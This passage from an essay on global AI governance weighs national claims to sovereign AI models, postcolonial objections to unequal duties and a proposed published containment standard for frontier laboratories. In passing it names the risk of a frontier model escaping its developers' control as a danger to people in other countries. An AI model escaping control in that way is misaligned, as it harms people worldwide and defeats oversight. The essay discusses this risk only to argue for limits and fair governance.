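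India made the broadest claim. Jahangir and Hendrix quote its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defending each nation's right to shape its own AI ecosystem, including "the development of its own models". IANS's *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN* (2026) reports that he also warned of misuse sharpening bias and described technology as a source of anxiety. But the right he claimed could cover very different models. A model that answers farmers' questions in Tamil endangers almost nobody abroad, so other states have little ground to object to it. A frontier model that might escape its developers' control could endanger people in other countries, and India has no more right than the United States to impose that risk.

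Together, these governments make two complaints. They are exposed to risks from a technology that others build, and they may also be shut out of building or using it. In IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026), Malaysia's foreign minister adds a more ordinary objection, that developing countries bear data centres' demands on water, energy and land while the main economic gains go elsewhere.

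Exclusion can make exposure worse, because a Nigerian bank that can't use the best models to find flaws in its software is easier to attack with those models. But the obvious remedy for each complaint can make the other worse. If the United States and China stopped developing more advanced models and let only their existing laboratories keep the best current ones, Nigerians would probably be safer but would be stuck behind. If the two countries published all their models' weights, Nigerians would get the technology, but so would anyone who wanted to attack a Nigerian hospital. To answer both complaints, an arrangement would have to limit the most dangerous work everywhere and give Nigeria reliable access to safer models and a real say in the limits.

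### Can anyone do without unequal duties?

One reply to the postcolonial objection is that strict equality would benefit powerful states. If all states had the same duties, the United States would seem to owe the world no more than Fiji does. Powerful states can also invoke sovereign equality for their own benefit, as the American delegate did when opposing the UN's scientific panel on AI.

Equal rules can do more than this reply implies. A rule that every state must secure any frontier laboratory on its territory applies equally to Fiji and the United States, but requires nothing of Fiji, which has no such laboratory. The reply is stronger on rescue and money. A compensation fund to which Fiji and the United States paid the same amount would be absurd, so some duties have to be unequal.

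Developing states have themselves asked for unequal duties, most obviously on climate. In its address, Nigeria calls for an energy transition that reflects "historical responsibility and capacity". It also demands at least two permanent Security Council seats for Africa, with the veto "for as long as it exists". Nigeria says it is ready to take on greater responsibility and cites its decades of peacekeeping as a qualification.

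On climate, Nigeria is asking strong states to carry more of the burden, which is consistent with an objection to hierarchy because it gives those states no power over anyone. Its demand that Africa share a privilege on the Security Council is hard to reconcile with that objection, though it's understandable that a government would want a veto while others have one. The mandates combined a burden with a power, and the postcolonial objection is strongest against the power.

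The most serious reply is that some risks need limits, whoever sets them. Yoshua Bengio warned the Security Council about a danger that "none can contain alone", The News International reports. A runaway system trained in Lagos would threaten Peru as much as one trained in Texas. A rule's origin also doesn't determine whether it is good. Bull pointed out that anti-colonial leaders relied on declarations of rights that Western powers had largely written.

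But good reasons for a limit can coexist with bad ones. In the Brussels Act of 1890, the colonial powers and several other states agreed to suppress the African slave trade. Because slave raiders used guns, the Act also banned imports of modern rifles into most of tropical Africa, with exceptions that let colonial governments arm their own forces. The slave trade was evil and guns made it worse, but the ban also left Africans less able to resist the armies that were conquering them. Someone in 1890 could consistently have supported ending the slave trade and objected to letting the conquerors decide who could own a rifle.

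### What survives of the objection

The objection shows that being responsible for people is a poor reason for deciding on their behalf, especially when the party claiming responsibility also profits from the decision. This counts directly against step 2 of the argument for AI privileges, and gives other states reason to examine any proposed limit for signs that it would mainly keep them subordinate. The objection doesn't show that leading AI states lack special duties, or that poorer countries should be free to build whatever they like.

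Suppose India wants to train a frontier model in 2029. If American and Chinese officials use unpublished criteria to decide whether India is responsible enough, they will have recreated the standard of civilisation. It would be much fairer for India to show independent inspectors that its containment meets a published standard that it helped to write. American and Chinese laboratories would also have to meet that standard or stop work.

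Perhaps no laboratory could meet the standard, in which case the rule should stop everyone. India could still complain that the United States and China kept the powerful models they had built before the rule existed, much as the five nuclear-weapon states kept their bombs. The two countries would have to retire any of these models that were too dangerous for India to build, or explain why they were safe in American and Chinese hands. India would have a good claim to use, on fair terms, any that were safe enough to keep.
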